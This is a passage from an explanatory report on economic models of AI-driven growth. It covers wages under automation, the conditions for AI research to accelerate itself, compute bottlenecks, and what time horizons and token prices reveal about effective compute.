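Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite complaint in a review based on about three hours of reading. He argued that the model in effect leaves out superhuman speed and quality. For example, highly capable AI might find ways to build chip factories much faster, but *GATE* keeps the cost of rapid expansion fixed. The model's most aggressive preset, based on 95th-percentile values, was much slower than the scenario he considered most likely.

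Potlogea and Ho's June post revised their expectations but not the model's equations, and it did not answer the reviews point by point. They note that sceptics criticise the model for leaving out robots, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers find it too conservative because it excludes rapid self-improvement of software. The model also excludes any effect of AI on general productivity, A. They infer from the criticism on both sides that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain about whether explosive growth will happen.

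Their case against extreme confidence is persuasive, since standard assumptions can produce either outcome. Criticism from both directions is weaker support for the model, because its omissions may not cancel out. The lack of a robot industry delays physical automation and faster software research brings other automation forward, but nobody has measured by how many years in either case.

### Automation and wages

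*GATE* has no wages, because a planner assigns people to tasks without a labour market. Korinek and Suh (2024) analyse wages directly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them as it displaces people from more and more of their work.

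The formulas above can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are nine digital workers for every person, ρ is −1, and people move to the tasks that pay best. Each person earns what one more worker would add to output. The table shows output and wages relative to an economy without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital fixed | Wage, capital grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|
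| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 4.5 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

When digital workers can do 60% of tasks, people's work is valuable because people are scarce on the tasks that only they can do. At 90%, too few of those tasks remain to keep people scarce, and a person's work is worth no more than a digital worker's. As the share rises from 80% to 90%, wages fall by about 70% while output still rises.

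Korinek and Suh prove that, under fairly general assumptions about saving, the effects of automation lie between two extremes: one where capital stays constant and one where it adjusts immediately to its optimal level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation moves too fast, wages can fall even if AI never becomes able to do every task.

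Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ mainly in how many very complex tasks exist and how quickly AI becomes able to do them. If complex tasks never run out, output and wages can rise forever at about the pace of the past century. In the most aggressive scenario, AI can do everything within five years, growth accelerates sharply and wages collapse. Compute may earn very high returns at first, but it earns the same as other capital once the economy has accumulated enough. They calculate that slowing automation could benefit workers significantly, though the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

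### Wages limited by the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages settle in the long run. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work, that each kind of work needs a finite amount of compute, and that the compute stock, Q, grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which growth requires, and supplementary work, which it does not. Energy production is a likely example of the first, and arts and crafts of the second. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

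Y = A × (Q + compute needed to replicate all human work),

where A is now the output produced by one unit of compute. People and chips no longer multiply each other's value, as labour and capital do in *GATE*. They simply add up, and output grows as fast as Q.

A worker's wage is then A times the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work that person can do. If a single H100 could replace someone, that person's wage could not stay above the yearly cost of running the chip. At a price of $30,000 and *GATE*'s 30% depreciation rate, the chip loses about $9,000 in value a year, and the yearly cost also includes electricity and a return for its owner. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cost of the compute.

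Whether better algorithms lower this limit depends on which tasks they improve. If they cut the compute needed for every task tenfold, each unit of compute produces ten times as much, so A rises tenfold and the wage stays the same. If they cut it only for translation, translators' wages fall. The single efficiency factor, S, describes only the first case, so it leaves out the uneven progress that would lower particular workers' wages.

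Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because Q grows and the amount of human work does not. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If replicating each one takes 10^15 FLOP per second, replicating them all would take about 250 times the peak capacity of all AI chips sold by the start of 2026. With Q growing 2.5-fold a year, chips would reach that capacity in six years, and people's share of income would fall below 1% after eleven. At 10^18 FLOP per second per worker, the top of Restrepo's range, both would happen seven or eight years later. This arithmetic assumes that AI can already do all work, so it shows how fast the share could fall but doesn't predict when that would happen.

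Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the level of wages than Korinek and Suh. He shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before, so the wider economy has to pay them at least that much. The argument fails if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land, because the separate economy would have to compete for it. The last row of the wage table illustrates both results, with wages returning to their original level if capital keeps up and falling by more than half if it does not. In both cases, wages end far below the peak they reached during the transition, which is the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

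The path there depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when AI costs no more than human workers, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are the obstacle, compute is already plentiful when a new method arrives, so firms automate the task at once, and wages can jump up or down.

### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth, largely because of how fast they think machines improve. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. They estimate that since 1950, machine productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the combined growth of workers' and general productivity. If firms had automated no tasks after 1950, productivity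 in American private business would hardly have grown.

They first calculate the effect of doing some tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This is the ceiling for people who cannot change tasks, with the cost share in place of f. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output, automating all of it would raise output by 50%. That gain depends heavily on σ, falling to 14% at 0.25 and rising to 238% at 0.75. It also excludes what the displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If they were equally productive in the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by 100%.

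Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, including the automation of research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output per person is only 4% above its previous trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. Growth eventually explodes if all tasks are automated, and eventually falls to 0.5% a year if people always do a small set of them. The paths in these two cases, and in a third case between them, are almost the same for 75 years, so slow growth over the coming decades would be weak evidence about whether an explosion follows.

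The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are expected to change. Its weakest input is the share of tasks automated in each period, which came from asking ChatGPT. ChatGPT's estimates for private business were 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. With these estimates, all productivity growth depended on automation, but if automation actually proceeded half as fast, at least 45% of that growth depended on it.

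Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Potlogea and Ho put his forecast for the gain in American output at less than 2% over the same ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his method with some different empirical inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

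Gains as small as Acemoglu's are plausible if AI takes over little work within the decade and saves only part of the cost of that work. For example, if AI made tasks that account for 5% of output 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.75%. Even unlimited AI labour in those tasks would raise output by only about 5% if σ is 0.5. Most of the gap between such an estimate and *GATE*'s therefore comes from how much work AI takes over in ten years. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast for one decade, while *GATE* describes what an economy could do if compute reliably extended AI to every task and a planner invested accordingly.

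*GATE* differs from Jones and Tonetti on cost as well as coverage. In *GATE*, each tenfold increase in training compute can make a newly automated task 100 times cheaper. A few years of such progress bring larger gains than decades of improvement at the rate Jones and Tonetti measured. Their economy-wide average may be a poor guide to tasks done by AI, because machines have improved much faster in some industries than in others. In the computer industry, their lower bound for the gap in annual improvement between machines and people is 14 percentage points, nearly three times the figure for agriculture.

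## Models in which AI improves its own algorithms

In *GATE*, a planner pays for research that raises algorithmic efficiency, S, but AI does not contribute to that research. If AI could do this research, S would contribute to its own growth. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. I. J. Good described a version of this loop in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion.

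Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which progress speeds up even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term to mean that AI would make advances in months that would otherwise take years. Both kinds of explosion require self-sustaining acceleration if they come from software alone.

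### The acceleration condition

Jones's law of research, with R for research effort, is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × R^λ.

Suppose AI does all the research and the compute stock is fixed. When S doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R = k × S for some constant k. Substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of S = θ × k^λ × S^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with S if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1. Doubling S doubles research effort, and permanently doubling effort eventually multiplies S by 2^r. Each gain in S therefore leads to a larger one if r is above 1, and to a smaller one if r is below 1, in which case progress slows.

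Chan and colleagues work through a case above the threshold, with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the sixfold yearly growth that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks. The table compares this case with an r of 1 and an r of 0.7 (a λ of 0.7 and a β of 1).

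| Doubling of S | Months if r is 1.39 | Months if r is 1 | Months if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 107 |

In the first case, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as today, and S would become infinite after 19 months if nothing intervened. With an r of 0.7, the same 512-fold gain takes nine years.

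All three columns start from today's pace, so they leave out the jump in research effort when AI takes over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that jump from the number of tokens a developer can generate. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute for about 10^13 tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. Even with an r of 0.7, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 126 times as fast at first, if researchers were the only input. Progress can therefore speed up sharply and later slow down when r is below 1.

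Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of S by that of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the feedback loop is strong enough to produce explosive growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers as the input and finds that software has probably improved faster than that number has grown. It concludes that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

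This evidence is suggestive but weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. They measure research effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which leaves out neighbouring fields that contribute ideas. The return also depends on which input is measured, and *GATE*'s return to research spending is much lower. The simple loop depends on the return to labour with compute held constant, because better software alone adds AI researchers but no chips.

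An average λ of 1.40 is also hard to interpret. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although duplicated work should make the effect smaller. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have checked the law only against growth of a few per cent a year. The law also implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress in a finite time, which is impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence.

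### More researchers or better ones

The justification for assuming that R is proportional to S depends on the kind of algorithmic progress. If a gain reduces the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run proportionally more copies of it as researchers. If it reduces the compute needed for training, a developer gets a more capable model but no extra copies. Chan and colleagues treat the two cases separately. For training, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, so they apply to the case where the link from S to research effort is less certain.

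A more general version sets R proportional to S^m, where m is the percentage rise in effective research effort from a one per cent rise in S. Repeating the derivation gives the condition

r × m > 1.

With an r of 1.39, m has to exceed 0.72 for progress to accelerate. If a threefold gain in training efficiency only doubles the effective workforce, m is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. The product of r and m is then 0.88, and progress slows down. But m could also be above 1. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one exceptional researcher, in which case the effective workforce would grow more than in proportion to training efficiency.

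In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", because the amount of AI labour grows without the AI becoming more intelligent. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to improve their own intelligence.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Training compute grew rapidly over the period that the estimates cover, and some innovations save more compute in larger runs. Historical estimates of r may therefore be too high, because they include gains that would have been smaller if compute had stayed fixed. But most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in the tools that models use, and including it would raise r.

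### Software, chips and the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors as a network in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could do so alone.

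An earlier set of slides by the same economists, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), gives a version of the condition that is easy to derive. The slides define AI labour as software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip, much like C = Q × S. AI does a share f of the tasks in each activity, and people do the rest.

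Suppose that AI labour rises by 1%. In software research, effort rises by f per cent, which eventually raises software quality by r × f per cent. Chip research responds in the same way, with its own r and f. AI labour in general research and in production raises output, which pays for more chips and more ordinary capital. Because AI labour is a product, the percentage gains add up. If they total more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the one before. With labour earning 60% of income, the condition is

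(r × f for software) + (r × f for chips) + (r × f for general research)/0.6 + (f for production) > 1.

| Activity | Return to research | Contribution if AI does everything | Contribution if AI does 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.825 to 1.3 | 0.83 to 1.3 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Production | none | 1 | 0.05 |

At the low end of its range, software research falls short of the threshold even when AI does all of it. Automating 5% of the other three activities adds 0.33, bringing the total to 1.15. About three quarters of that 0.33 comes from chips. Similarly, in the 2026 paper's simulation, which is calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

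The condition determines whether growth eventually accelerates, but gives little indication of when. AI developers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The slides leave out construction time and the extra cost of rapid expansion, both of which would delay the contribution from chips. They also use a formula in which human and AI labour can always replace each other. According to the 2026 paper, the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, which is consistent with the ceiling formula for output. But, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

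Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It describes acceleration as more likely when all three operate together. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. They suggest that the software loop, which is the fastest, is also the least certain to sustain itself.

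### Is the loop strong enough now?

The simple condition applies after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. It splits m into two elasticities, so that acceleration requires

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

To calculate the return, the paper uses the 2024 estimate that S triples each year. Research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled each year, so research effort has too, and the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on the Rosetta Stone scale. A regression across models gives a slope of about 6.5 points for each logarithmic unit of training compute, so doubling compute adds 4.5 points. The remaining elasticity must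 therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%. To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineering productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which implies a gain of about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09). In this calibration, doubling S raises research effort by 48%, less than the 100% needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

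According to the paper, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. The paper also says that the gain per point is probably rising, since an average over 16 points can hide a much larger effect from the latest ones. The threshold is also uncertain. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year and only the growth of S varies.

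| Growth in S per year | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% |

At Ho's guess of tenfold progress, the estimated gain of 9% would already exceed the threshold. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is correct. The threshold would rise again if research effort grew faster, and effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. The paper leaves this out of the calculation because it lacks information on how laboratories divide their research spending and its figure for S also dates from 2024.

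The capability slope could be too high, because a regression across all models mixes the effect of more compute with the effect of better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the slope across all models was about 30% higher than the slope within model families. If the 6.5 is too high by the same proportion, the true slope is about 5 and the threshold rises to 20%.

### The product assumption in the calibration

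The regression measures how training compute affects capability, while the condition depends on how better algorithms affect it. The paper treats the two effects as equal, but acknowledges that this relies on the product form and fails if savings depend on scale.

The parameter γ from the discussion of training experiments shows how much this matters. Effective training compute is then S × F^(1+γ), where F is raw training compute and S measures only improvements at a fixed scale. A one per cent rise in F has the same effect as a rise of (1 + γ) per cent in S, so the elasticity of capability to S is only 6.5/(1 + γ). The return to research also falls, because part of the measured threefold progress came from larger training runs. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the two corrections give the following thresholds:

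- With a γ of 0.045, the value for later changes to the transformer, each point must raise research productivity by 17%.
- With a γ of 0.33, the value for the change from LSTMs to transformers, each point must raise it by about 35%.

The second figure would apply only if current research produced innovations as dependent on scale as the transformer. Without an estimate of γ for current methods, the threshold could lie anywhere in this range or outside it.

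A single S also leaves out differences between algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers two processes whose compute requirements are added together, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half of the compute for a training run. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run still needs 55% of the original compute, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. However efficient that process becomes, overall efficiency can't rise more than twofold. The paper calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

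AI may also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, because developers can quickly check whether a program trains a model faster, while much other work is harder to verify. S could then accelerate while economic output did not. Growth models rule this out by assumption if they use one value of C to determine both research ability and the share of economic tasks AI can do.

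### Experiments and the compute bottleneck

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding AI researchers may bring little if the supply of chips is fixed. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. In the formula for combining tasks, if the two inputs have equal weights, a thousandfold rise in researchers with fixed compute raises research effort 266-fold at an elasticity of 2, but only twofold at an elasticity of 0.5.

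In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in relative prices. They found that labour and compute are substitutes in their baseline specification, which counts research compute directly, but complements when compute is measured relative to the size of frontier models.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, and laboratories respond by using four times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is ln 4/ln 2, or 2. Now suppose the largest training run has also grown tenfold, and useful experiments have to grow with it. Each experiment costs five times as much as before relative to a researcher, and laboratories can run only 0.4 times as many per researcher. The elasticity is then ln 2.5/ln 5,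 or 0.57.

The same distinction determines whether better algorithms relieve the bottleneck. If useful experiments keep a fixed size, doubling S halves the compute each one needs, so the number of experiments can grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. If each experiment has to use a fixed share of a frontier run's compute, better algorithms don't help, because they make experiments and frontier runs more efficient by the same factor. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs.

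They also give reasons to expect smaller experiments to be enough. Developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolations. AI researchers could also use approaches that need less compute, or find improvements by reasoning without experiments. But one extrapolation they cite, the 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues, led to wasted compute in large runs, so it also shows the risks of extrapolation.

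*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggests two ways to get better data. A laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its teams receive or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. But small changes in these inputs have similar effects whether the elasticity is high or low. In the equal-weight example, doubling only the researchers raises effort by 46% at an elasticity of 2 and by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5. The effects differ greatly only when labour is far more abundant than compute, a situation no laboratory has yet observed.

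Evidence on inference compute also suggests diminishing returns. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers brought gains for longer. The result covers one task and the agents available in 2026, so it is better evidence of the loop's present strength than of its strength after full automation.

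### How long each round takes

In the equation for the simple loop, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, AI researchers must find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before they benefit from it. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines whether growth can become infinite in a finite time.

He argues that growth can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, because each round adds a finite amount, however large. The generation time therefore has to approach zero fast enough for the total time to remain finite. The gains can be small, provided they do not shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite.

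Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which digital researchers design faster computers. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 3.75 years, and speed then grows exponentially, rising 16-fold every year, instead of becoming infinite.

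The same limit applies to the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues. Its ninth doubling takes about 16 days, whereas a frontier training run can take three months or more. Developers could improve an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these approaches can help. With a fixed generation time, growth can still outpace any exponential if the gain per round keeps rising, but S stays finite at every date.

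Ord expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time, and describes a plausible sequence. Progress first continues at the pace of human research, then accelerates as automation shortens each round. Once the rounds cannot get much shorter, growth settles at a much higher exponential rate, then slows as the algorithms approach their limits. Because growth rates rise for a while even in this sequence, a few years of rising rates would be weak evidence of an explosion without limit.

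He also warns that an infinite value on one measure can coexist with modest abilities on another. If an AI system stops making errors on a set of tasks, its average time between errors becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. Similarly, current methods might fail at work whose quality no program can check, even with unlimited effective compute. An explosion in C would therefore not guarantee that AI could do every task in the economy.

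### The distance to software limits

The return to research must eventually fall below 1, because no algorithm can improve forever. How much progress happens before then depends on how far current software is from its limits. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute, the training data available, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the best possible algorithm.

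The table gives a rough idea of a ceiling's effect by applying *GATE*'s formula for one to the 17-month example. Without a ceiling, the growth rate of S in that example would rise without limit.

| Ceiling on S | Fastest progress, relative to today | S when progress is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 3.7× | 800 |
| 10^10 | 330× | 8 × 10^8 |

With *GATE*'s default ceiling of 10^4, progress never becomes ten times as fast as today, even though r starts well above 1. With a ceiling of 10^10, it becomes ten times as fast once S has risen about 900-fold. These results depend on research getting steadily less productive as S rises to the ceiling. If research productivity stayed constant until S was close to the ceiling, the lower ceiling would allow a much larger acceleration.

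## What AI in use shows about the conversion

In economic models, effective compute determines what AI can do, what its work costs and how much labour it supplies. Researchers can roughly check all three assumptions against records of AI in use. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where AI agents are common and researchers can count both the work and the tokens it takes.

### Capability and training compute

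METR measures the capability of AI agents by their time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the horizon as a function of effective training compute, S × F, where F is the raw compute of the training run. It assumes that S follows Jones's law of research, with experimental compute as the only research input. This rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because extra researchers, human or AI, do not make S grow faster.

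In the long run, S then grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at a rate g,

growth rate of the time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × g,

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from one per cent more effective training compute. The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at fairly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

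Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for how the developers divided compute between parameters and data. A single S also requires parallel slopes. But both families are transformers from about the same time, so the test would not detect the kind of scale dependence that separates transformers from LSTMs.

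Their estimate of ε is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. At that rate, moving from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (160 hours) requires about 70,000 times as much effective compute, or 4.9 powers of ten. That is between Davidson's FLOP gap of 4 and the 5.9 in *GATE*, but it only weakly supports either figure, because a horizon on software tasks does not measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

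The same equation gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A doubling every seven months is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives a rate of 2.62 for effective training compute. If raw training compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.39 of this, and the remaining 1.23 corresponds to 3.4-fold annual growth in S. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from their data, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 37. This estimate includes post-training, unlike the 2024 estimate from text prediction.

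The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slow growth. There is also tentative evidence that ε declines as models get larger. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

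The causal claim depends more on the assumptions than on the data. Research staff and compute both grew smoothly over the same period, so it is impossible to tell from the trends alone which input mattered. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI researchers, whose contribution could change the result much more.

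Later measurements of time horizons can test whether the past ratio between horizon growth and compute growth still holds. If horizons grew faster while compute growth stayed the same, some part of the model would be wrong, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up research, but the measurements alone would not identify the cause. The measurements can't yet test the forecast of a slowdown, because OpenAI's projected compute stays near its past trend until about 2028, and until then the model and a simple extension of the trend predict similar horizons. Horizon estimates also become unreliable when the horizon exceeds the length of most tasks in the test.

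Comparing companies would provide an earlier test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year for both, the model predicts that Anthropic's horizon should grow about a fifth faster than OpenAI's. The comparison would be rough, since the spending includes the cost of serving customers and laboratories learn from each other's methods.

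High scores also do not guarantee that AI can do a job. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the institute's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the institute's standard for employees.

### Prices of tokens and finished tasks

If a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars, falling prices for AI services should reveal how fast H and S rise together. The price of a finished task, however, has four parts:

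price = tokens per task × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup.

Hardware efficiency lowers the cost per FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency lowers the product of the first two terms. The markup can change without any technical progress. If a company cuts its gross margin from 60% to 40% while its costs stay the same, its price falls by a third, and an economist who ignored margins would mistake this for a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Longer reasoning raises the price of a task. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model writes four times as many tokens per task, the task becomes only 2.5 times cheaper.

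Token prices and task prices can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. Token prices also differ widely between models. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate robots, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each used a little over 900 million tokens on the same 84 tasks. At list prices, Astra's tokens cost about $9,900 and DeepSeek's $34. Both totals include failed tasks, so they don't give the price of completed work.

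Studies that follow token prices report the fastest declines. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead priced whole benchmark runs by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token price they found on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

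The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 11.7-fold a year on the AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a software test, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but with 13 data points the 90% interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by using open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the markup on these models low, so the researchers attribute part of the price difference between open and other models to shrinking margins. They then divided out the improvement in hardware. The table shows the results of applying this method to their findings, using the rates for all models and for open ones.

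| Test | Yearly fall in cost | Due to margins | Due to hardware | Due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |

The result of about threefold a year is close to the 2024 estimate of 2.7-fold for training, which gives some support to economic models that use one S for both training and inference. Replacing the hardware rate with the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for recent purchases lowers the result only to 3.1-fold. The choice of AI models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model on GPQA Diamond, not just those with the best combination of price and score, the cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, which leaves no algorithmic progress after the hardware adjustment.

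These prices can also be used to check *GATE*'s trade-off between training and inference. If effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, the model's default implies that tasks still needing extra inference become at least 100 times cheaper each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The faster decline for harder work is consistent with such a trade-off, but the default looks too steep unless few of the benchmark questions still depended on extra inference.

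While the cost of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved at about half the overall rate. A new capability may therefore be too expensive to replace many workers when it first appears. In Epoch AI's example, a job that initially costs $50,000 costs $500 two years later if costs fall tenfold a year. A growth model that assumes firms adopt AI as soon as it can do a task needs to include this delay or an explicit comparison of AI costs with wages.

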